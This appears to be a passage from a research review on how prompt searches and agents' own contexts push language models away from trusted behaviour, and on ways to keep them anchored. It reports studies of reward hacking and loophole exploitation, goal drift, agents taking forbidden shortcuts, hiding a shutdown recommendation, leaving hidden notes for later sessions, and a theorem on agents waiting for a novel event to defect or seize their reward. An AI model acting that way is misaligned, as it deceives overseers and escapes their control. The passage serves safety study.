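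Safety training might also lead a search to favour euphemistic prompts. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues found that models often refused when asked directly to find loopholes in regulations, but almost never refused when the same task was framed as maximizing a score. A prompt that openly tells a model to cheat may therefore be refused, and lose to one that gets the same result in innocent language. The winning prompt would then be less informative to a human reader. In the sycophancy environment, however, the winning prompt was blunt.

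### How much does freezing the weights help?

Liu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with search methods that don't change the model's weights. They built 32 simulated environments from real regulations whose loopholes legislators or courts had later closed, and removed the amendments that closed them. A model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote plans to score highly, but wasn't told to look for loopholes. The researchers measured what share of the known loopholes its plans rediscovered. Another 40 environments contained loopholes they had planted, half in realistic settings and half in fictional worlds.

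All methods had the same number of attempts. In iterative prompting, a rule was added to the prompt whenever the model exploited a loophole, so the model had to look for another. Reinforcement learning used the same growing list of rules. EvoPrompt kept a population of candidates and used a language model to combine and alter them.

| Method | Real regulations | Planted, realistic | Planted, fictional |
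|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| EvoPrompt | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, and its plans there matched known loopholes more often than the other methods' plans did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its weight changes, which they say let it keep exploring after each loophole closed. But its lead over best-of-n was less than eight points, and it was not the best method in either setting with planted loopholes. In one simulation, though, where the model had to increase engagement on social media, reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as iterative prompting. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against treating that figure as a general measure of how much better training is than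 prompting at exploiting a score.

Freezing the weights therefore gave some protection on realistic tasks, but the frozen model still found between 43 and 54 percent of the real loopholes. The exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate, because a language model simulated the consequences of each plan and, in a separate call, judged the matches. None of the methods produced a reusable system prompt like GEPA's, so this is only indirect evidence about such prompts.

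The experiments also tested a KL penalty, which is used in training to discourage a model from moving away from the original model. In three of the environments, the penalty hardly reduced the share of loopholes that reinforcement learning found. Perhaps many of these strategies were not far from the model's ordinary behaviour, which would fit with best-of-n finding so many of them.

Repairing a prompt could be harder than the sanitization experiments suggest if optimization continues afterwards. When Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning on five environments from 10 to 100 rounds, later plans often kept the same exploit but sounded more compliant with the rules added to stop it. A prompt search that resumed after each round of deletions might also preserve the exploit in more compliant-sounding language, since it would keep any wording that restored the lost score. Biddulph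 and Carroll tested deletion only after the search had finished.

### Prompts that memorize their training tasks

An optimizer that reads the training examples can also copy their answers into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, using an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The score was zero if the answer was wrong, and otherwise depended on whether the citations existed, were relevant and supported the claims. GEPA had 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and the final test used 500 tasks on topics that appeared in neither set.

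The agent's two system prompts grew from about 1,070 words to 3,610, and nearly half of the winning text was an answer key for the training questions. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on the new topics, so well under half of the apparent gain carried over.

The answer key didn't cause this difference, since the memorized answers earned no extra reward even on the exact questions they came from. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to luck in choosing the best of several prompts with a noisy judge and few examples, the same kind of luck that Giummarra and colleagues estimated. The real improvement came from general advice, and a human-written version of that advice reproduced most of the improvement.

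This result supports both views of readable prompts. People could identify the useful strategy in the text and write it out themselves, which is hard to do with a change in weights. But a reader looking for signs of cheating would naturally have blamed the answer key, and it took an experiment to show that almost half of the prompt had no benefit.

When Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA a single number instead of comments on each part of the score, the resulting prompts did worse on new topics than the starting prompt. Gaming was also worst with the weakest graders. So detailed feedback here mainly helped the optimizer find advice that worked on new topics, although such feedback can also expose a grader's flaws to the optimizer.

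Whether overfitting limits exploitation depends on what the prompt has overfitted to. A memorized answer is useless on a new question, so it can do little harm beyond lengthening the prompt. But a trick that raises the grader's scores carries over to every new task scored by the same grader, so testing on new tasks won't reveal it unless the grader changes too. Lumer and colleagues checked their result with a judge from a different model family, and the gain persisted. Wahi's boilerplate about contracts would probably have passed a test on new contracts with the old judge, because that judge gave higher scores for certain terms regardless of the contract.

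Prompt search does the most harm when it derives a general instruction from a few faulty examples. In Wahi's system, a software error had marked some contracts as compliant although reviewers had objected to them. One lacked legally required tax clauses. The model correctly pointed this out, but its answer was scored as a mistake. In response, the optimizer deleted the tax compliance rules from the prompt, so the model no longer had them for any later contract.

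## Can an agent change its own context until the anchor stops holding?

In the searches described so far, a separate program chose the context. An AI agent can reach a new context without such a program. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its context, takes an action, such as running a command or writing itself a note, and receives the result. The software adds each action and its result to the context, so the agent's actions keep changing the distribution from which its next action is drawn.

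An agent drifts into a context if its ordinary actions happen to lead there. It selects a context if it brings that context about, or waits for it, because the context serves its goal.

Drift doesn't violate any bound on selection. Suppose an agent writes a note at every step. Each note has a 0.1 percent chance of being dishonest while the agent's record is clean, and a 50 percent chance after the first dishonest note. At step 200, the chance of a dishonest note is about 9 percent. No selection has taken place, because this is a search in rounds with only one candidate per round. A tester who sampled whole runs of 200 steps would see the 9 percent, while one who sampled only first steps would see 0.1 percent because first steps are the wrong reference context.

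### How agents drift

The simplest form of drift is repetition. In one experiment in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), one in every 1,000 training examples was a looping text. These examples barely affected the model's predictions early in an output, but once the model began looping, the chance that it would continue rose towards 100 percent. The two-coin predictor would behave the same way after producing a run of heads.

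A model's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free record, so length also had an effect. Larger models were no less affected by past errors, but recent models that reason before answering were not affected.

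Accurate feedback doesn't always stop the process. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. Having the failed call in the context apparently makes the model more likely to repeat it, and the error message is too weak to offset that effect.

Agents can also lose track of their goals. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio and examined why some failed to return to their main goal after a period of pursuing another. Drift decreased when the researchers replaced that period with one long message repeating a single token, and increased when they replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences, particularly in agents already prone to drift. Imitation of patterns in the context therefore contributed more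 to drift than the context's length did.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agent was told to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pushed it to invest in companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models stuck to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly adopted the drift and took it further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

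A model's own earlier actions can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its instructions to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models usually did.

These results suggest that the newer models rarely start drifting on their own but may continue drift already in their context. An agent that takes over another agent's work can therefore inherit a context that it would almost never have produced itself. The evidence is narrow because every takeover in the main test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and stronger models have since appeared.

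### Memories that keep what scored well

Many agents carry notes from one task to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a risk in agents that store their highest-scoring attempts and retrieve them for similar tasks. Such an agent runs a search in rounds, although nobody set one up, because its outputs are selected by score before they return to its context.

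In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of harmless software problems three times and summarize the strategies it had used. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without these summaries in its context. Adding the summaries lowered the refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, although the model's weights never changed.

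In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 records of past actions and the feedback they had earned, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each record to an agent with a new request. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro chose whatever had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the company. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds that nobody had asked for. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, this experiment tested how agents respond to such a memory, not how often they would build one. Simulated conversations, in which the agents built up their own records, gave similar results.

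Flawed feedback can mislead an agent within a single task too. In 2024, Pan et al. and McKee-Reid et al. studied in-context reward hacking, in which a model that repeatedly revises its work exploits flaws in the feedback without any change to its weights. *COBALT* (2026) tested this with programming tasks in which some test cases were wrong. The models could revise their own programs but not the tests. Even the latest models it tested showed considerable in-context reward hacking.

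In these experiments, researchers or memory software determined what entered the context. None of the experiments shows an agent choosing a context for the effects that context would have.

### Close to the copy, far from the original

The main argument that an agent might select such contexts comes from *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). It concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning with a limit on their KL divergence from a model that imitates people. Developers train chatbots in much the same way. The developer trusts the policy of the people being imitated, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and hopes that an agent close to the imitator will also be close to the people.

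This hope can fail. For example, suppose a trusted operator never presses a certain red button, but an imitator assigns a 1 percent probability to pressing it.

- The divergence of the operator from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent.
- An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it.
- The agent's divergence from the operator is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the operator never does.

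An agent with a budget of 4.6 nats could press the button every time, since ln 100 is about 4.6. Training an imitator makes the operator's divergence from it small, but the imitator can still give a little probability to actions that the operator would never take.

The main theorem shows that more training data need not remove that leftover probability, even for an ideal imitator. This imitator, which Cohen and colleagues call ξ, is a mixture of every program that could be producing the actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data comes in.

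Suppose an event E happens for the first time at time t, after a history h. The theorem guarantees a policy π that achieves an expected utility above v and satisfies

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) bits.

The published statement divides the right-hand side by log 2, but the proof supports this slightly tighter version. The symbols have the following meanings:

- U is the utility function, which scores a complete history of m steps between 0 and 1.
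- v is any number below the best expected utility that a policy could achieve after h, assuming that observations follow the imitator's predictions. It can be as close to the best as one likes.
- E is a set of histories, such as all those in which the power has failed.
- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes whatever stands in the brackets.
- ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gives to the history. The proof needs the product v · ξ(h) to know when its search for a good policy can stop, and one can adjust v to make the product a simple number.
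- d is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. It is the same for every U, E, t and m.
- KL(π ‖ ξ) covers all the agent's actions from time t to step m together, for whichever observations make it largest.

The proof builds a misbehaving twin for every program in the mixture:

1. Let π be a policy that searches through possible policies until it finds one with an expected utility above v, and then follows it.
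2. For each program in the mixture, write a twin that behaves identically until E happens and follows π afterwards.
3. The twin is longer by at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the theorem. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, the original and the twin make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights.
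5. When E happens, the twins together hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it.
6. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is never more than Δ bits, so its average, the KL divergence, isn't either.

Suppose an imitator has watched an honest cashier for years without a power cut. The explanation "honest until the first power cut, then takes the money" fits the record as well as "always honest". If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the imitator gives that explanation about a millionth of the weight it gives the simpler one. An agent with a budget of 20 bits, or 14 nats, can then take the money with certainty at the first power cut.

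The agent can also save its budget. It uses none while it acts as the imitator would, so it can wait for a suitable event and then use it all. Cohen and colleagues worry most about an agent clever enough to see that it can get nearly perfect reward only by seizing control of how people reward it. A utility function that adds up rewards takes very little code, which keeps K(U) small.

### Why more data barely helps

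The bound doesn't depend on how many trusted actions the imitator has seen. More data can help only when simple events have already happened, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. But a second result shows that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log log log t.

The proof uses the arrival of a given time step, T, as its unprecedented event. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. However much time has passed, some larger number has a short description, such as ten to the power of a trillion. The result is weaker for this, because that step may come long after the agent has stopped running. Cohen and colleagues argue that novelty is also common in practice, since self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous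 datasets.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, does not help either. An agent limited by total variation distance raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its utility function. These can include actions that a perfect imitator would never take, whereas a limit on KL divergence would keep the probability of those actions at zero.

### The silent teacher

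Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model that served as the imitator and also played a student in a conversation. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and learned by reinforcement learning. Each student reply earned it between 0 and 1 points, depending on how positive a separate program rated the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, and the agent's design kept it within a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. Best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples to reach a KL of 20 nats.

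With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, so each exchange used few tokens and the agent could collect 0.5 points many times. Much of the budget went on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. The agent also used some of it once to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the agent used almost all of it on the same plan, with moderate success.

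The agent had in effect prompted itself. Its first turns were unlikely text, but they made similar text likely in later turns, as the surprisal bound allows.

Under a 10-nat limit, the agent could behave this way every time only if Mixtral did so in at least one of about every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that people do it even that often, for instance by repeatedly saying nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you". The agent was therefore probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose Mixtral's own teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7 percent of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7 percent of the time.

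Longer conversations did not reduce the problem. Doubling the length to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence per token. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. So a limit that looks strict per token can allow a permanent change of behaviour.

### How far the argument carries

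Real language models are not mixtures of all programs and follow Bayes' rule only loosely, so they may not give useful weight to a twin that turns bad after a power cut. Cohen and colleagues reply that their ideal imitator is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so if it causes trouble, real systems might too as they become more careful. They also cite OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

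The bound is also too large to explain the silent teacher. The agent succeeded with twenty nats, which is about 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary program code. A program that searches for good policies would need far more. The agent didn't have to specify a search because Mixtral already predicts that silence tends to continue. For real models, the important quantity is the number of nats an agent needs to switch to a harmful pattern that the model already knows, and the theorem doesn't provide it.

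The experiment was also mild, since the teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high score, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not confirm that policies with nearly perfect reward are simple. The experiment is still the clearest case of an agent choosing a context because that context served its goal. But the agent learned to do this through training, so the experiment isn't evidence that a model with fixed weights would work out the same strategy for itself.

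### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is a cautious imitator. It ranks the programs that might explain the trusted actions by their current weight, and keeps a program only if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every program ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more programs. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept programs gives it.

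Suppose two programs survive. One gives a 30 percent chance of opening a valve and a 70 percent chance of leaving it shut, while the other gives 50 percent to each. The new imitator opens the valve with probability 30 percent, leaves it shut with probability 50 percent, and asks a person with the remaining 20 percent.

If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true program, the true program survives forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from them. Limiting the agent to b nats from the imitator therefore also limits it to b nats from the people. The misbehaving twins may survive too, but they can no longer do harm, because the imitator gives an action probability only if every surviving program does, including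 the true one.

This repairs the copy without changing the agent's goal, but it has drawbacks. The agent sometimes has to stop and wait for a person. Cohen and others proved earlier that the imitator's requests for help become rare, since the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But we can't tell much from this about how many requests there would be at first. If the true program is long, its starting weight is tiny, α has to be even smaller, and a great many programs that disagree with one another may survive. The method would also restrict an agent that could outperform people by acting differently from them.

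The largest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers every important explanation.

### How much the situation changes behaviour

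Two studies from 2026 measured how features of an agent's situation affect undesired actions. They are relevant because an agent that acts for long enough will encounter or create many different situations.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models on seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of credits. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight variants of every task, for 210 runs per variant across the seven tasks.

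| Variant | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| Agent under observation | 6 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden and approved procedure blocked | 37 |

Agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rules allowed it in 18 of those 86. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 percent, while raising the stakes made no difference. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

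In 83 cases, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the transcripts that the agent had used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these, it had tried the approved procedure first. Its context then contained the failed attempt, but the study can't separate the effect of that record from the effect of the shortcut being the only option that still worked. Small changes to the context could reverse much of the increase. When the researchers reran the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a policy reminder cut this to four, as did adding an approved way to report the obstacle.

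Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, worked on a larger scale at the UK AI Security Institute. They varied 12 features independently across 11 simulated environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one environment, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down. The features with the largest effects were:

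- whether the instructions gave the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicted with what people in the scenario wanted
- whether the instructions discouraged actions that people would disapprove of
- whether the instructions encouraged the model to act independently

In 92 percent of the cases where goal instructions or goal conflicts had a clear effect, they increased unsanctioned behaviour. The effects were much smaller for the more capable models when Järviniemi and colleagues left out four environments where the "unsanctioned" choice was arguably reasonable, such as asking a user to confirm an email before sending it.

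The way they built the environments is also evidence. Their first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they revised them, in some cases about a dozen times, until it appeared. In the final data, 21 percent of samples showed it. They also chose conditions and allocated samples to learn as much as possible about a rare behaviour, so that figure is not an estimate of everyday risk. But the revisions show that a short search by hand can make previously unseen behaviour appear regularly.

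The studies differ on whether models act for the sake of consequences, which matters because an agent would have to anticipate a context's effects to select it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that whether an unsanctioned action would succeed made little difference to models' behaviour, which they take as some evidence against strongly consequence-driven behaviour. In the other study, agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it was useful and once when it wasn't. The results may differ because Järviniemi and colleagues' cues about success were subtle, as they note, whereas an agent short of credits can easily see that a transfer would solve its problem.

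One of the seven tasks comes close to a direct test of selection. The agent resolves support tickets and can pass information to the next shift through an approved queue. The shortcut is to leave hidden notes for its own future sessions, which would give those sessions a context that nobody else had approved. Three other tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, so agents left such notes in at most 13 of the 240 runs of this task. Even then, the agents may have meant only to keep the work going, and neither study tested whether an agent would write notes to change how it later behaves.

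## Can the anchor be kept while prompts are searched?

Agents and prompt searches both change the context, and the anchor changes with it. A developer can try to keep something else fixed, such as the context used to judge outputs, the source of the prompts or part of the model's internal state. Alternatively, the developer can accept that the anchor changes and measure, before release, how easily it does.

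### One reference for every prompt

The most direct repair searches over prompts but judges every output by its probability under one reference context r. Suppose the search has found a prompt x. A checker could then work like this:

1. Draw an output y under x.
2. Keep y with probability C · P(y | r) / P(y | x), or always if that number exceeds 1. C is a limit fixed in advance, such as 1,000.
3. After discarding y, return an ordinary sample drawn under r instead.

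An output gets through step 2 with probability at most C · P(y | r), and step 3 adds at most P(y | r). So for any x, including a soft prompt, no set of outputs becomes more than C + 1 times as likely as it is under the reference context. Best-of-n with n = C + 1 has the same bound. The search can reduce the number of samples needed, but it cannot make an output common if best-of-n would almost never find it.

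That restriction is too strict if the reference is an empty context. Suppose someone asks for a French translation of "The cat is asleep on the sofa". The correct translation might have a probability of one half after the request and 10⁻¹⁵ without it. With C = 1,000, the checker would keep it about once in 500 billion tries. The checker can't distinguish a correct translation from a feared output, since both are rare when nobody has asked for them.

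The reference therefore has to include the task, and someone has to decide which words state it. "Translate into French" clearly does. But in "write to the supplier as a ruthless negotiator would", the word "ruthless" may be what the user wants and may also make the model lie. If the reference includes the word, the checker accepts the lies, but without it the checker may reject a good letter. If the reference includes the whole prompt, r equals x and the checker never rejects anything.

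The usual training penalty has this last form. *Align-Pro*, by Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes it as comparing the trained model's answers to a prompt x with the original model's answers to the same x, so it ignores any shift that x itself causes. In the paper's own set-up, a user writes x, a second model rewrites it as x′, and a frozen model answers x′. This suggests a more useful division, in which x can be taken as the reference and the rewriting as the search.

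Much then depends on how the user happened to phrase x, as with the xenophobia question that Angell and colleagues reworded. Averaging the reference over many wordings would make it less arbitrary, but the harmful answers to the xenophobia question would no longer be rare under the averaged reference.

### Anchoring the prompt as well

If the prompts come from a trusted distribution, the bound for random prompts applies, and choosing the best of N multiplies the average probability of a feared output by at most N. Trivedi and colleagues analyse a prompt-writer that training can shift. It starts as an ordinary language model that writes x′ with probability ρ₀(x′ | x), and training maximizes

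average reward − λ · KL(ρ ‖ ρ₀).

The reward depends on the frozen model's answers, and λ sets the price of moving away from ρ₀. The best possible prompt-writer is

ρ*(x′ | x) = ρ₀(x′ | x) · exp(R(x, x′)/λ) / Z(x),

where R(x, x′) is the average reward of the answers to x′ and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no prompt becomes more than e^(1/λ) times likelier than under ρ₀. The probability of any set of outputs can also grow by at most this factor, which is about 148 when λ = 0.2 and about 485 million when λ = 0.05. When λ is large enough, this limit restores the anchoring argument with a new baseline, the frozen model answering the original prompt-writer's prompts. Testers can sample from that baseline, and they need to, because everyday rewordings may already make feared outputs common.

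A real prompt-writer only approximates ρ*, and limiting its KL divergence from ρ₀ instead would leave the loophole that Cohen and colleagues found. With a budget of 20 nats, the prompt-writer could produce the same prompt every time, even one that ρ₀ produces only once in 485 million tries.

The main theorem in *Align-Pro* concerns reward, not safety. It bounds how much reward the best prompt-writer gives up compared with a model retrained for the same reward. The bound adds two distances, each multiplied by the maximum reward, and subtracts a third quantity:

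- the distance between the retrained model's answers and the frozen model's, which no prompt-writer can change
- the distance between the frozen model's answers to x and its answers to the untrained prompt-writer's version of x
- λ times the KL divergence between the trained and untrained prompt-writers, which is subtracted.

A small bound would mean that prompting can raise the reward nearly as much as retraining, which is desirable only if the reward is right. In the experiments, GPT-4 preferred the answers to rewritten prompts in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the other was a tie. An anchor on the prompt alone cannot prevent large changes in the response, because a slight change in the prompt can change the response profoundly, which Trivedi and colleagues list as a limitation.

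Other methods simply favour prompts that are likely text, as Nando Tezoh and colleagues did for a single answer. Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, look for prompts with a low value of

U = −log P(prompt) − Σ log P(correct answer | prompt, question),

where the sum runs over a few worked examples. Their sampler also accepts or rejects small changes at random, but uses a gradient to suggest them. Several copies run at once, some of which accept bad changes more readily, and the copies can swap prompts. In one test, the sampler had to fill in a missing line of a poem by Li Bai. A single copy stayed stuck on the wrong line, while nine copies found the right one.

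Zhou and Ou then used the sampler to improve prompts for 24 short tasks, with six examples per task. Average accuracy rose from 60.0 to 63.2 percent, and a run took about ten times as long as the method that had written the starting prompts. Accuracy rose on thirteen tasks and fell on nine. More than two thirds of the average gain came from one task, naming the second letter of a word, where accuracy rose from 10 to 63 percent. On the Membership task, U fell by more than half while accuracy dropped from 81 to 49 percent. The sampler had added a rule about length to the prompt that probably suited only the six examples.

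The fluency term is a weak anchor for another reason. It appears once in U, while the other term grows with the number of examples. If a less natural prompt raises the log-probability of each answer by half a nat, the gain over six examples offsets 3 extra nats of surprisal in the prompt. Over six hundred examples it offsets 300 nats, roughly the surprisal added by replacing a 20-token prompt with random tokens. This weighting is correct for inferring which prompt lies behind the data, but for safety the penalty would have to grow with the number of examples.

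Keeping a prompt fluent doesn't preserve its meaning either. For choosing the larger of two animals, *BayesPO* produced a prompt about taking "two numbers" and finding the "more significant" one, and accuracy rose from 51 to 66 percent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues replaced a question about who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles with a fluent one about an award for the best men's player in 2018.

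Restricting the search to fluent English doesn't keep the model near its usual behaviour either. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models harmful questions, and the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of them. After role prompts in plain English, such as one that casts the model as a violent eco-extremist, the rates were between 65 and 88 percent. By the surprisal bound, twenty ordinary tokens can carry enough bits for a far larger shift. A trusted distribution therefore has to be much narrower than fluent English, such as a list of approved edits, but narrowing it limits what the search can find. Human review of the winning prompt helps, though reviewers can miss phrases that subtly encourage an exploit.

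### Holding the internal state in place

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for each token between input and output. Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over the answers. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the default assistant. They call the resulting direction in the space of activations the Assistant Axis.

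Let v be this direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be a token's activations at some layer. The projection ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant's end. Activation capping applies the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If the threshold τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the rule changes nothing. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their samples, which is close to the default assistant's average. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

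No prompt can push the projection below τ in those layers. But no theorem connects the projection to the probability of a feared output, so the effect on behaviour has to be measured. With role prompts, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When a prompt cast Qwen as a broker of insider information, the capped model still played the part but suggested legal alternatives or refused.

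These figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they come from the best of many settings, chosen for its results on these same tests. Even a 60 percent cut leaves a rate of 26 to 35 percent, down from 65 to 88 percent. The most important limitation here is that Lu and colleagues used a fixed collection of role prompts and didn't search for prompts that work despite the cap. They also tested no frontier or reasoning models.

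A single direction is also a crude measure of behaviour. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, but the model answers harmful questions much more often when it plays a demon. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that pushing activations in a chosen direction can damage unrelated abilities, and that the damage varies sharply with the layer and the strength of the push. A cap should do less harm than a constant push, because it leaves most normal activations unchanged.

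However, what counts as normal depends on the context. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. The model's ordinary state lay below the English threshold in all 30 other languages, so a cap set in English would alter the default assistant in all of them, most of all in languages with little text online. Someone must again choose a reference, here a threshold for each language, and a prompt can change which language the model uses.

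The English axis can also work in other languages. Across nine languages, a strong push towards the assistant's end cut the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 percent, and at that strength the English axis did about as well as each language's own axis.

### Searching before release

A developer can also run the search first and treat the result as a measurement. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, defines the conditional distance of a behaviour as the smallest number of trainable vectors that brings a model's prediction error on examples of that behaviour below a threshold. When there is no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for the point at which adding vectors stops reducing the error. The table gives some of the errors for two small Pythia models.

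| Behaviour (size of model) | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one token (410 million weights) | 19.8 | 0.16 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating five tokens (410 million) | 17.3 | 2.24 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 0.02 |
| Repeating nine tokens (410 million) | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.56 | 0.002 |
| Finding a path on a small board (410 million) | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
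| Predicting chess moves (160 million) | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

Repeating a token takes almost no prompting. Chess kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, and even then the model struggled to produce legal moves.

Nordby also tried to undo a model's chat training with a soft prompt. The chat version of TinyLlama predicted ordinary web text slightly worse than the original model. When both were given soft prompts of 64 vectors, the difference shrank by about two thirds. The prompted chat model still wrote dialogues, but was much more willing to do questionable things as the assistant.

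Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, so a perfect search that failed with 64 vectors would rule out every text prompt of 64 tokens, at least for that set of examples. But the searches in the table were imperfect. With 16 vectors, the error for five repeated tokens is higher than for nine, which Nordby attributes to unstable training. On the path task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, perhaps because training stopped too early. A failed search therefore shows only that one optimizer, with one budget and one number of vectors, didn't find the behaviour. Real contexts can also run to many thousands of tokens, and the test covers only behaviours that someone thought of and could supply examples of.

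A successful search shows that some input brings the behaviour out, but not that anyone could type that input. It may not show that the model had learned the behaviour either, since Genewein and colleagues got good predictions from untrained transformers with soft prompts. Running the same search on an untrained network, as a control, would show how much the soft prompts contribute by themselves. A second control, running the search on a model with a planted behaviour, would show how often it misses a behaviour that is there.

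### An agent that reads mostly tool output

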